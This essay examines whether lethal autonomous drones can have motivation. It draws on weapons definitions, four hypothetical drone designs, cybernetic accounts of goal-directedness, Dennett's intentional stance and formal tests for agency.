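# Can a Purpose-Built Program Have Motivation? The Case of Lethal Autonomous Drones

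## The question and the four example drones

A lethal autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once someone has switched it on. Many of the weapons that armies discuss under this name are drones, which are aircraft with nobody on board. Such a drone searches an area, corrects its course when the target moves or the wind pushes it aside, and attacks. Engineers built it to do this, but people watching would naturally say that it is hunting or that it wants to hit its target. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such a machine has motivation, meaning something in it that moves it to act towards an outcome, or only behaves as if it does.

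In October 2014 the philosopher John Searle reviewed two books about the future of computing for The New York Review of Books. One was Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which warns about machines more intelligent than people. Searle found it easy to imagine robots "programmed by a conscious mind to kill every recognizable human in sight". But he thought it unrealistic that computers would set out to destroy people for reasons of their own, because "the machinery has no beliefs, desires, and motivations" (reprinted in The Hedgehog Review, 2014). *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) responds to Searle's similar claim that such machines have, literally speaking, "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency".

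The physicist Max Tegmark took the other side in the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, which lists the belief that machines cannot have goals as a myth. He wrote that a heat-seeking missile's behaviour is "most economically explained as a goal to hit a target", and that someone being chased by one would probably not be reassured by the claim that machines can't have goals.

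Tegmark and Searle disagree less than they seem to. Tegmark attributed goals to the missile only in what he called a narrow sense, that of goal-oriented behaviour, and set aside whether it is conscious or has any sense of purpose. Searle accepted that a robot could track people down and kill them, but held that only its programmer had a mind. A reader could accept both positions and still not know what to call whatever inside the missile makes it turn when the aircraft ahead of it turns. Tegmark would call it a goal, but Searle would deny that it is a motivation.

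### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

The American armed forces use the definitions in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to use force against it. The class includes weapons that an operator can watch and override, as long as they can attack without waiting for the operator. These definitions date from January 2023. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that.

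The directive has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself to a tank is semi-autonomous if a person chose that tank, however sophisticated its guidance is. A group must be a particular one, such as a specific formation of tanks, rather than all tanks of a certain model.

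An operator somewhere else actively controls a remotely piloted drone, so when it turns left, the explanation is the pilot's reason for turning left. Nobody is steering an autonomous weapon when it turns, so it is tempting to look for the reason in the machine.

Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In its running draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) provisionally agreed to describe such a weapon as one or more weapons integrated with other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in to carry out those tasks. The weapon still counts if a person has set the target's parameters or if it is used only to destroy objects. Reaching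 Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* relates that in September 2025 the chair's draft had only "select and engage", and delegates argued over adding "identify". The dispute matters because a weapon has to satisfy every verb in the list, so each added verb may exclude some weapons.

The wording continued to change in 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists another draft from June and then a final report. While the group was finishing that report, its chair put on record an understanding that the description depends on what a system can do, not on the purpose it was designed for, according to an automatic UN transcript. The chair said the group had considered proposals to include purpose but had not adopted them. The chair also distinguished between a formation that the attackers have selected and a class of objects from which the weapon selects. The Pentagon draws a similar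 distinction.

So "autonomous" means less in these documents than in philosophy, where it usually means governing oneself by ends or principles of one's own. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the American definitions rest on the role of the human operator, not on the sophistication of the technology. A crude machine can therefore count as autonomous when a very sophisticated one does not, and we can't infer from the label whether a drone has motivation.

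Some weapons already in use appear to meet the definitions. The main example in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (summer 2026) is the V2U, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that waits in the air for a target and destroys itself when it strikes). Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous after Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without contact with an operator. The Israeli Harpy, which has attacked radar emitters since the early 1990s, arguably qualifies too. A 2021 UN report described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya against convoys and retreating forces without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted with full autonomy, but its manufacturer rejects that description. The facts about the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril,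 are fairly clear, but its classification is in doubt. It can run a whole mission alone, but an operator reportedly still makes the final decision on each attack, so policy keeps it semi-autonomous. *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (Bächle and Bareis, 2025) considered fully autonomous weapons largely a "conceptual possibility", but it meant weapons completely beyond human control, a much stricter standard than the Pentagon's. No treaty yet settles the matter, although 128 states agreed in November 2026 to start drafting an international instrument (The Brussels Times, *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, 2026).

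### Four simplified drones

Real weapons mix several methods of control, and outsiders seldom know exactly which. Four simplified, hypothetical types make the differences between these methods easier to see. Suppose an officer releases each drone over the same area to find and destroy an enemy supply truck and kill its driver. Nobody chooses a particular truck, and nobody is in contact with the drone after its release. All four therefore meet the American definition of an autonomous weapon, and they might look much the same from the ground. To look for the goal in each drone, it helps to ask what an engineer would have to change to make it go after something else.

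The *homing drone* senses only the angle between its heading and the direction of a certain kind of signal. It has a fixed rule that turns this angle into a steering movement, and a condition for when to attack. It has no map and makes no forecasts. The best candidate for a goal is the rule's zero point, where heading and signal line up and no correction is needed. But the zero point is only an angle, and nothing on board describes a truck, let alone a destroyed one. An engineer would redirect the drone by changing the signal that its sensor responds to. Tegmark's missile belongs to this type.

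The *planning drone* stores its goal, a description of an outcome such as "the truck is destroyed", separately from its sensors' record of what is where. It can also predict what each available action would lead to. It searches through possible sequences of actions, compares the predicted results with the goal, and carries out the sequence that comes closest. If events differ from its predictions, it searches again. An engineer could turn the drone from an attacker into an escort by changing the goal to "the truck arrives safely", without altering the record or the predictions. This design resembles philosophical accounts that explain action by beliefs and desires, since one part of the machine tracks how things are and another specifies how they are to be. It is harder to say whether this is enough for the drone to have a desire.

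The *trained drone* uses a neural network to turn camera images into steering commands. This network is its policy, which determines what the drone does based on what it senses. Nobody wrote the network by hand; a program trained it by scoring many simulated flights with a reward function, which gave points for hitting a truck and perhaps deducted some for wasted fuel. The program adjusted the numbers in the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, and the designers then fixed those numbers. The drone carries only the network, not the reward function, so it receives no points in flight.

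It is therefore not obvious where the trained drone's goal is located. The reward function refers to trucks but is not on board, and the network that is on board has no line that reads "truck". The designers had a truck in mind, but the network may have learned something different. If every truck in the simulation was green, for example, the drone may have learned to chase green things. To give it another target, the engineers would probably have to train it again.

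The *language-directed drone* uses a language model, which is a network trained on a large amount of text to produce more text. The model receives an instruction such as "find and destroy a supply truck in this area", along with reports from the sensors. It writes out what to do next, and ordinary flight software carries that out. The drone carries the model, the instruction and a running record of the mission so far. Its goal seems to be in the instruction, which anyone can read and an engineer could retype in seconds, but the instruction has an effect only because training gave the model a disposition to act on instructions. That disposition is as hard to locate as anything in the trained drone.

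This drone can also answer questions. If asked why it turned back, it might reply that it wanted to reach the truck. The model learned from the writing of people, who often explain themselves this way, so the reply is rather weak evidence that the drone wanted anything. The example is plausible. According to Just Security, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out in February 2026, partly over the use of Anthropic's language model Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

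### What "motivation" can mean

The question is hard partly because the word "motivation" covers several things that usually occur together in people. When a woman gets up at night for a glass of water, something in her sends her to the kitchen rather than the garden, and this can be called the *directing cause* of her behaviour. She also has a *desire* for water, which leads her to the kitchen because she believes there is a tap there. And she feels a persistent, uncomfortable thirst, which is a *felt urge*.

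A cause that directs behaviour, a desire and a felt urge can each occur without one of the others. A cause inside a seedling directs it to bend towards a window, but hardly anyone would say that the seedling desires the light. A man may want to file his tax return by Friday, and do it, without feeling any urge. A former smoker may feel an urge to smoke for years without that urge directing anything he does.

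All four drones have a directing cause, though of very different kinds, and neither Searle nor Tegmark has any reason to deny it. A drone needs nothing more to have a "goal" in Tegmark's sense. Whether any of the drones has a desire depends on what a desire is, and theories differ on that. If the inner arrangement is what matters, the planning drone looks like the strongest candidate. Nothing in the four descriptions gives a reason to suppose that any of the drones has felt urges. Searle would regard that as decisive against desires as well, because he held that a mind requires consciousness and that computers have none. Someone who thinks that desires need not be felt would reject that inference.

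Even once the meanings of "want" are distinguished, people who argue about whether a drone "wants" its target may be asking different questions. Some may be asking whether the statement is literally true, and others whether it helps to predict the drone. Sailors can plan by the sunrise even though the sun does not literally rise. Similarly, thinking "it wants me" may help a truck driver predict a drone that turns after him at every crossroads. How well this works depends on the drone. If he disappears into a tunnel, he might expect the drone to wait at the other end because it wants his truck. The planning drone might do that, but the prediction fails for the homing drone, which has lost its signal.

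Saying that the drone "wanted" something makes no difference to the driver, which was Tegmark's point. It might matter a good deal to those who investigate the attack afterwards, because it can draw attention away from the people who built the drone and sent it out. The GGE on LAWS wrote in their draft that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Ned O'Gorman, the communication scholar who answered Searle in The Hedgehog Review, agreed that computers have no psychological reality, but he thought the greater danger was already present, in that people "behave as though computers believe, desire, and move". A commander could consistently treat "it wants the truck" as the best available prediction of what the drone will do, believe it to be literally false, and remove it from the incident report.

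## Goal-directed behaviour: correcting course towards a target

During the Second World War the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device for anti-aircraft gunners that would use tracking data to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces to this work a short essay they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, which became central to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The essay is a good starting point for discussing the drones because its notion of purpose is so minimal. Behaviour is goal-directed if it keeps tending towards one outcome when circumstances change, and an observer can test for that without settling whether the machine has a mind.

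### The classification of 1943

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed studying an object only through its inputs and outputs, leaving aside how it is built. They defined "behaviour" as any change of an object in relation to its surroundings, then narrowed this class in four steps.

Behaviour is *active* if the object itself supplies the energy for it. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, which only uses the energy of the air. A drone with a running motor is active.

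"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls active behaviour *purposeful* if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. It defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A collision is one example. By this definition, not all machines are purposeful. A clock serves a purpose, but its hands don't move towards any final condition. A person can use a gun for a purpose but can also fire it at random, because nothing in how the gun works ties it to a target. The paper does, however, call a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism intrinsically purposeful.

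"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls purposeful behaviour *teleological* if negative feedback controls it. The error, which is the difference between the object's position and the goal's, determines what the object does next, and its action tends to reduce that error. (Positive feedback adds to a signal instead of correcting it, as in some amplifiers.) A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but uses no feedback, since it is over before any new information about the frog could alter it. The paper is slightly inconsistent here, because it also says that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", on the ground that some signal from the goal must direct the behaviour at some time.

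Feedback-controlled behaviour is *predictive* if the object responds to where its goal will be. An amoeba follows a source, while a cat runs to where the mouse will arrive. The cat has to foresee only the mouse's path, but someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to foresee both the stone's path and the target's. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls this second-order prediction.

Scientists distrusted the term "teleology" because it suggested that a future event could cause a present one. In feedback, a present error causes a later correction, so a fully deterministic machine can be teleological in this restricted sense.

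### Forty degrees off course

A tracker that starts 40 degrees off course and turns through half of its measured error at each step cuts the error to 20 degrees, then 10, then 5. If the target then swerves and adds 30 degrees, the error rises to 35, and the same rule reduces it to 17.5, 8.75 and about 4.4. A second craft with the same starting error follows a fixed script of turns of 20 degrees, then 10, then 5, then 2.5 and so on. An observer could not tell the two apart until the target swerves. After the swerve, the script has only 5 degrees of turning left, so the second craft stays at least 30 degrees off course.

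In general, if *e* is the error, *k* the share of it that the tracker corrects (one half in the example), and *s* any shift of the target, the next error is (1 − *k*)*e* + *s*. If the target stays still, the error shrinks towards zero for any *k* between 0 and 2. If *k* is 2.5, the tracker overcorrects so much that the error grows, for example from 40 to −60 to 90. Rosenblueth and colleagues described this kind of failure in a light-seeking machine that swings past the light, swings back even further, and finally misses. They compared it to the tremor of patients with a damaged cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

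The formula also shows why prediction helps. If the target moves 10 degrees further at every step, the halving tracker never catches up. Its error settles at 20 degrees, because the target's next movement then cancels each correction of 10 degrees. A tracker that adds the expected 10 degrees to every turn brings its error towards zero.

The biologist Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosophers Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel later developed accounts of goal-directedness based on two marks, and the tracker has both. Tugby (2024) summarises them in *The property of goal-directedness*. A system has *plasticity* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different routes. It has *persistence* if, within a certain range, it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. The tracker shows plasticity because it still converges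 when it starts 60 degrees off, whereas the scripted craft ends up 20 degrees wide. The tracker shows persistence when it recovers from the swerve.

Neither definition mentions a designer, and Tugby explains why. An intention is already directed at an end, so a theory that explained a machine's goal by its designer's intention would only explain one purpose by another. A machine's goal can also differ from what its designer intended. Tugby cites Rosenblueth and Wiener's 1950 observation that a weapon might be organised in a way that makes it kill innocent people, contrary to its designer's intention. In this sense of "goal", a drone may have a goal that nobody meant to give it.

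### Taylor's objections and the missing target

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) objected to the 1943 essay from its first definition onwards. He pointed out that if any change in relation to the surroundings is behaviour, a perfectly static object "behaves" whenever other things move around it. He also noted that the essay never defined "correlation". In the ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship, which is a very weak condition for a goal. The most serious difficulty he raised was how to pick out the goal of a lifeless thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo that hits a ship reaches a definite position in relation to the ship, but also in relation to the nearest lighthouse. Perhaps we choose the ship as the goal only because we know what people want from torpedoes.

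In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener defended the behavioural approach against Taylor, who they said seemed to reject nearly everything in their essay. Their example, quoted in *The Things We Do*, is a car that follows a man to run him down. The driver may be a human being or a set of mechanical controls. If the car moves the same way in both cases, a behavioural account of purpose has to treat them alike.

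The tracker may provide a more direct answer to the lighthouse problem. The torpedo turns if the ship moves, but it would not turn if someone could move the lighthouse. An observer can therefore discover the goal by changing one thing at a time and seeing what the machine compensates for, without asking what anyone wanted. The authors' reply did not persuade Taylor. In a rejoinder, printed with the other two pieces in the October 1950 issue of Philosophy of Science, he sketched his own account, which brought in belief and desire.

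This test only works when there is a target to move. The homing drone may spend most of its flight over an area with no truck in it and no signal to measure. It then has no error to correct, and there is no object to which it could be related in the way the 1943 definition requires. People would still say that it is looking for a truck. Tugby discusses the same problem using an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches at a mousehole and no mouse comes out. The crouching alone fits the hypothesis that the cat is after a mouse, but it also fits the hypothesis that the cat is after a bird.

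Appealing to what would have happened doesn't fully solve the problem. On this account, the cat was after a mouse because it would have caught one if one had appeared. But if the owner would have offered the cat salmon at that moment, and the cat would have gone for the salmon, then it would not have caught the mouse, even though it really was waiting for one. Adding "unless something gets in the way" doesn't help, because nobody can list everything that might get in the way. If an obstacle is simply whatever stops the cat, the amended claim is trivially true and can't show that the cat was after a mouse.

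Scheffler himself worried that the repair attributes too many goals. The cat would also have gone after a bowl of cream, had one appeared, but it was not crouching for cream. Tugby doubts that any such analysis will succeed. He explores the idea that being directed at a goal is a real property of some systems, and that what they would do is only a symptom of it.

For the homing drone, the equivalent of the cream is a decoy. The drone would turn towards a passing truck, but it would turn just as readily towards anything else that gave off the same signal, so its dispositions pick out the signal rather than the truck. The planning drone is an easier case because it stores the description "the truck is destroyed" whether or not there is a truck. Some philosophers have proposed that stored representations of this kind determine every system's goal, but Tugby objects that simple goal-directed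 systems don't seem to have such representations. This objection is a problem for a theory meant to cover all goal-directed systems. We can still say that the planning drone is directed at a truck that isn't there while the homing drone, strictly speaking, is not.

### The marble in the bowl

A marble in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom wherever it starts, and returns there if someone nudges it. So it is plastic and persistent, yet hardly anyone would say that it has a goal. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, argues that no amount of added complexity solves this problem. Nagel had tried to exclude such cases by requiring the variables that govern a goal-directed system to be independent of one another, a condition that Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls somewhat obscure. Bedau goes through several readings of it and finds a counterexample to nearly every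 one:

- If the condition is that at least two independent variables govern the system, a pendulum on a rubber band passes, because gravity and the local temperature both affect its swing.
- If there must be two independent *restoring* forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet passes.
- Nagel later suggested that the system's own structure must bring about the balance between disturbance and correction. His example was the governor of a steam engine, which no longer regulates the engine once someone disconnects it. But a marble also stops returning to the middle once someone smashes the bowl.

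Requiring the causes to be complicated and indirect doesn't separate goal-directed behaviour from other behaviour either. Bedau imagines a pendulum with a balloon, an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and a rubber band whose length varies with the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge. This pendulum is no closer to having a goal than an ordinary pendulum is.

Bedau himself proposes that behaviour is goal-directed only if it is of value to something. A marble in a bowl could become part of a goal-directed system if it served as a creature's organ of balance, or if people used it to check whether a surface is stable. By this standard, a drone would qualify because it is useful to the people who launch it. This is hard to reconcile with the driver's situation, because if a fault launched the drone when its use benefited nobody, the drone would still turn after his truck exactly as before.

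A simpler difference between the drone and the marble is that the marble has no energy supply of its own, so the 1943 classification excludes it at the first step. More importantly, the homing drone has a part that measures the error and uses the measurement to direct power from a separate source. When the marble is off centre, its position on the slope produces the returning force directly. Bedau's pendulums, however elaborate, also have no part that measures how far the bob still has to go. But whether a machine has such a part is a fact about its inside, so anyone who relies on this difference gives up the idea that behaviour alone is enough for goal-directedness.

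Biologists have had a similar argument about organisms. Okasha reports that Ernst Mayr considered an inner program the essence of a goal-directed process and thought feedback made the process more precise. Okasha also notes that Mayr and Nagel both assumed goal-directedness is an objective feature of nature, and he questions whether that assumption was justified. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) cite a recent assessment that biologists still have no consensus on what "goal-directedness" means.

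### A robot that shoots at blue

The blogger Scott Alexander's essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a machine much like a crude armed drone. It moves forward, sweeps its camera around, fires a laser at anything whose blue value in the image passes a threshold, and then moves on. Anyone watching would conclude that its goal is to eliminate blue objects.

Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram. Every time the robot enters, it ignores the projector and fires at the hologram, without effect. He also imagines a lens over the camera that inverts colours, so that yellow things register as blue. The robot does nothing to prevent anyone from fitting the lens, and afterwards it shoots at yellow things. Adding an intelligent module that understood holograms perfectly would make no difference as long as the firing program stayed the same. Alexander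 concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", meaning that it carries out its program and does not try to minimize or maximize anything. Any goal of eliminating blue belonged to the people who commissioned the robot.

By the standard of persistence, Alexander is right that the robot doesn't have the goal of reducing the amount of blue. A system with that goal would have to compensate for the hologram and the lens, and the robot compensates for neither. It doesn't check whether a shot worked, so it has less feedback than the homing drone. But this doesn't show that the robot has no goal in any sense, and neither does the fact that its mechanism explains its behaviour. A thermostat also just does what its mechanism makes it do, and it still keeps a room at 20 degrees. One could say that the robot is directed at hitting whatever registers as blue, which remains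 true with the lens on. Alexander would call this overfitting, since a more convoluted goal can be made to fit each new failure. With a robot this simple he has a point, because the program is a shorter and better description of what it does.

Being fooled, however, is weak evidence against having a goal, because organisms are fooled in the same way. Hill and colleagues argue that a marker for the relevant thing, rather than the thing itself, triggers a goal-directed action. Blood platelets, for example, have no receptor for injury itself but respond to a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that injury exposes. Mistakes and mimicry are possible because different things can carry similar markers. The homing drone's signal is likewise a marker for a truck, and a decoy mimics that marker. But clotting in the wrong place is a mistake because it harms the organism, whereas striking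 a decoy is a mistake only by the standard of the people who wanted a truck destroyed.

### A description of the outcome

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought that a goal needs more than persistence. In the "Intentions" section of *The Society of Mind* (1986), he describes Builder, a system that stacks blocks. If someone knocks down its tower, Builder rebuilds it, but it only finds blocks and places them on other blocks. Minsky argues that we should make sure Builder contains something like an image or description of a tower before we agree that it wants one.

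In *Difference-Engines*, Minsky defines a difference-engine as a machine that contains a description of a "desired" situation and has parts that respond to differences between this description and the actual situation. Each part acts in a way that tends to reduce the difference that activated it. The idea came from the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon developed in 1957. In Minsky's simplified version in *Intentions and Goals*, the program compares its descriptions of the present and the future situation, lists the differences, and starts with the most serious one.

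A stored description solves the problem of the missing target and separates the planning drone from the marble, but it leaves open what the description refers to. In a comment beneath *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Wei Dai imagines a version of the robot that predicts the results of its shots and prefers a world without blue. This robot represents the world as a flat grid of cells with colours of their own. The real world is not such a grid, so it is unclear what the robot "actually wants". The meaning of "truck" in the planning drone's description is likewise limited by the drone's sensors and its model of the world.

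Minsky thought it futile to ask whether a difference-engine "really" wants anything, since the question "seeks a distinction where none exists", except in the mind of an observer. "Words should be our servants, not our masters", he wrote in *Intentions*. He argued that even a rolling ball fits the scheme, because the eighteenth-century physicist Jean Le Rond d'Alembert had shown that one can predict its path perfectly by treating it as a difference-engine whose goal is to reduce its own energy.

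This goes too far by Minsky's own criterion. The description of low energy is in d'Alembert's equations, and nothing in the ball corresponds to it. The planning drone, by contrast, stores its description in memory, and an engineer who edits that description changes the flight. This difference between the ball and the drone doesn't depend on who observes them. Minsky may well be right that his scheme can't settle whether it is also the difference between wanting and not wanting. He conceded that the scheme leaves out much of what people mean by having goals.

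### Which drones pass

The homing drone passes the test of persistence and plasticity, but only for the modest outcome of keeping its heading on the signal. Like the amoeba, it follows without predicting, and when the signal disappears it has nothing to correct towards.

The planning drone passes on every count, prediction included, and is very nearly a difference-engine.

The trained drone also passes the test for goal-directed behaviour if it still tracks its target after swerves and gusts that it met in training, but it is hard to tell which outcome its behaviour is directed at. For example, it may have learned to chase green things instead of trucks, which an observer could check by presenting it with a red truck next to a green tractor.

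Whether the language-directed drone can correct its course depends on the loop between the model and the sensors. The drone has feedback if reports of a missed turn lead the model to write a corrected next step. If the model wrote out the whole mission at the start and the flight software carried it out, the drone would be no different from the scripted craft, however sensible the text sounded. The instruction describes an outcome, but only trials can show how reliably the model returns to pursuing it when something goes wrong.

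So all four drones can pass this test, and so can a thermostat, a steam-engine governor, and the kidneys and muscles that keep the water content of our blood near 90 per cent. We can explain what a kidney does without saying that it wants water. A driver who changes direction twice and sees the drone follow both times has good evidence that it will follow a third time, but almost none about which of the four drones it is.

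## Wants as a way of predicting a machine

A driver who expects the drone to follow him a third time is treating it as if it wanted his truck. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting the *intentional stance*. The observer treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and works out what such an agent would do. ("Intentional" here means about something, as a belief is about a truck, not deliberate.) Dennett held that if this method predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, there is no further question of whether the system really has beliefs and desires. On that view, the driver can find out whether the drone wants his truck without looking inside it.

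### Three ways to predict one turn

Suppose the planning drone is following the truck along a valley road when the truck disappears behind a hill. The road comes out at a bridge, which the drone can reach by flying left round the hill or, more slowly, by flying right.

An observer who takes the *physical stance* predicts the turn from the laws of physics and the drone's physical state. Dennett called this "the standard laborious method of the physical sciences", in a passage that Orseau, McGill and Legg quote in *Agents and Devices* (2018). The observer would need to know the charge in every memory cell and the flow of air over the wings. They could then in principle calculate that the drone will bank left, but nobody could finish the calculation before the truck reached the bridge.

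An observer who takes the *design stance* assumes that the drone works as its engineers intended. According to the manual, the drone predicts the result of each available route and takes the route whose result is closest to the stored outcome. Someone with a copy of the program could run it on the same sensor record to see which route the drone would choose. People predict what alarm clocks will do in much the same way, without knowing any electronics.

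Dennett's intentional stance lets an observer predict what a system will do without knowing its physics or design. The observer works out what the system ought to believe, given its location and what it has sensed, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. The observer then expects it to do whatever is rational given those beliefs and wants. For example, if a drone saw a truck take the road behind a hill, an observer might reason that the drone believes the truck is heading for the bridge and wants to destroy it. Because left is the quicker route, the observer predicts that the drone will turn left.

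This saves much work but relies on more assumptions. The design stance fails if a part is broken. The intentional stance also fails in that case, as well as when the engineers designed the drone badly or when it has information that the driver lacks, such as a report that the bridge is closed. If ice on a wing makes the drone veer right, only physics explains the turn. The recipe also gives the wrong answer for the homing drone, which has lost its signal, as it does for the truck in the tunnel. So whether the stance works depends on the machine and not only on the observer's habits.

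### McCarthy's two conditions

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, distinguished whether it is legitimate to ascribe beliefs or wants to a machine from whether it is useful. He considered it legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He considered it useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, explain or predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it.

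If we say that a person believes the truck is behind the hill, we imply that he will look there and that he will stop once he learns the truck has left. Both are also true of the planning drone. Hardly any of this is true of the homing drone, so we aren't justified in attributing that belief to it, even if doing so occasionally gives a correct prediction.

McCarthy was willing to say that a thermostat can believe the room is too cold, too hot or all right. He thought that ascribing mental states is most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, such as thermostats, but most useful for machines whose structure we know very incompletely. The driver knows the drone in this incomplete way. McCarthy added that we sometimes need mental terms to express what we know about a machine's state. For example, an engineer may know from a log that the drone expects the truck at the bridge, but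 not know which memory cells record this. The engineer may then have no other brief way to describe the drone's state.

### Are the patterns real?

As the sailors' sunrise showed, a successful prediction doesn't by itself make "it wants the truck" true. Dennett's fullest answer to this worry is his 1991 essay "Real Patterns". He proposed that a pattern exists in some data if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item. The description can be useful even if it contains some errors.

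Dennett's main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off switches on if exactly three are. One shape made of five cells, the glider, reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. Gliders aren't part of the rule, and strictly speaking nothing on the grid moves. But someone who thinks in terms of gliders can predict, without computing every step cell by cell, that this one will be 100 squares further along the diagonal after 400 steps, unless it runs into something. Dennett concluded that the glider is a real pattern, which an observer can use to make predictions or fail to notice.

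He thought the same of beliefs and desires. In an earlier essay he imagined Martians who predict human behavior entirely from physics. They would foresee every finger movement of a stockbroker placing an order, but would not see that many different movements would have placed the same order. The planning drone shows a similar regularity. It went left round the hill, but would have gone right if the left side had been closed. A physical calculation of the actual flight gives only the left turn, whereas "it wants to reach the truck" covers both cases.

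Dennett accepted that, on his view, two observers might describe the same behaviour with different beliefs and desires, each making some errors, and there might be no further fact about which of them was right. Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor, who regarded desires as inner representations that cause behaviour, thought this account of desire was too weak. For them, the pattern in the drone's flights is only evidence of a desire, and the desire itself would have to be something inside the drone.

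### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned "useful" into a number, which Dennett never did, by comparing two kinds of description of the same record of movements. A *device* description lists the system's response to each situation. An *agent* description consists of a goal and the assumption that the system mostly does what best serves that goal. They then used Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to calculate the probability that the system is an agent.

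Suppose that in each of eight trials a craft meets a new arrangement of obstacles with four possible detours, and that it takes the best one every time. If it has the goal of getting past, it takes the best detour with probability 0.9. If it follows a fixed script that takes no account of the obstacles, it takes the best one with probability 0.25. The observer is sceptical and gives the goal a probability of only 0.1 beforehand. Afterwards it is

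0.1 × 0.9⁸ / (0.1 × 0.9⁸ + 0.9 × 0.25⁸) ≈ 0.9997.

Each success multiplies the odds in favour of a goal by 0.9/0.25, or 3.6. The probability of a goal is 0.29 after one success and 0.59 after two.

The result depends heavily on how much the trials differ and on the rival hypothesis. If all eight trials used the same obstacles, a script that was right once would be right every time, and the probability of a goal would rise only to about 0.16. If the rival hypothesis were a simple reflex that also found the best detour nine times out of ten, eight successes would leave the probability of a goal at its starting value of 0.1.

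In their own experiments, Orseau and colleagues initially treated the device and agent descriptions as equally likely. They moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle could respond only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which still allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. Described as an agent, it could have any of the balloons as its goal and make mistakes at any rate.

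Running in circles and following the walls were both classified as the behaviour of a device, although an observer might say that the triangle following the walls wanted to avoid them. When the triangle flew directly to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured an agent by about 940 to 1. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, even though it needed only 36, because few simple rules would have led it to a balloon that was so hard to reach. Neither description fitted random movement well, but the device description fitted it slightly better.

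One of their informal examples is the policy network of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which plays well even without searching ahead, just by reacting to the position on the board. A mechanical description of the network is an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. The trained drone is the same kind of machine, so by this standard the case for describing it in terms of wants is stronger than for the homing drone, whose rule fits on one line.

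### What if the controls worked backwards?

What a system did may also reflect a lucky fit with its circumstances. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water as well as anything could, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They propose to count a system as an agent only when it would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

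Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The ground is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it heads left, with probability 0.3. If the ice changes so that the mouse usually slides the opposite way, these figures swap. If the mouse learns of the change and starts heading left, then it was heading right because that was the likelier way to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues use this idea in an algorithm that changes each mechanism in a system in turn, checks which behaviour adapts, and infers which parts make decisions and what those decisions are for.

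A similar experiment would cross the drones' controls, so that a command to turn left turns them right. The homing drone would keep following its rule. If that rule normally halves its error at each step, the error would now grow by half each time, from 40 degrees to 60 to 90, so the drone is not an agent by this test. The planning drone would reverse its commands if someone corrected its predictions of their effects, or if it could learn from its failed turns. Otherwise it would fail as the homing drone does. The definition allows for this, because it depends on what the system would do if it were aware of the change. The language-directed drone might notice from its reports that every command to turn left was turning it right, but only a trial could show whether it would.

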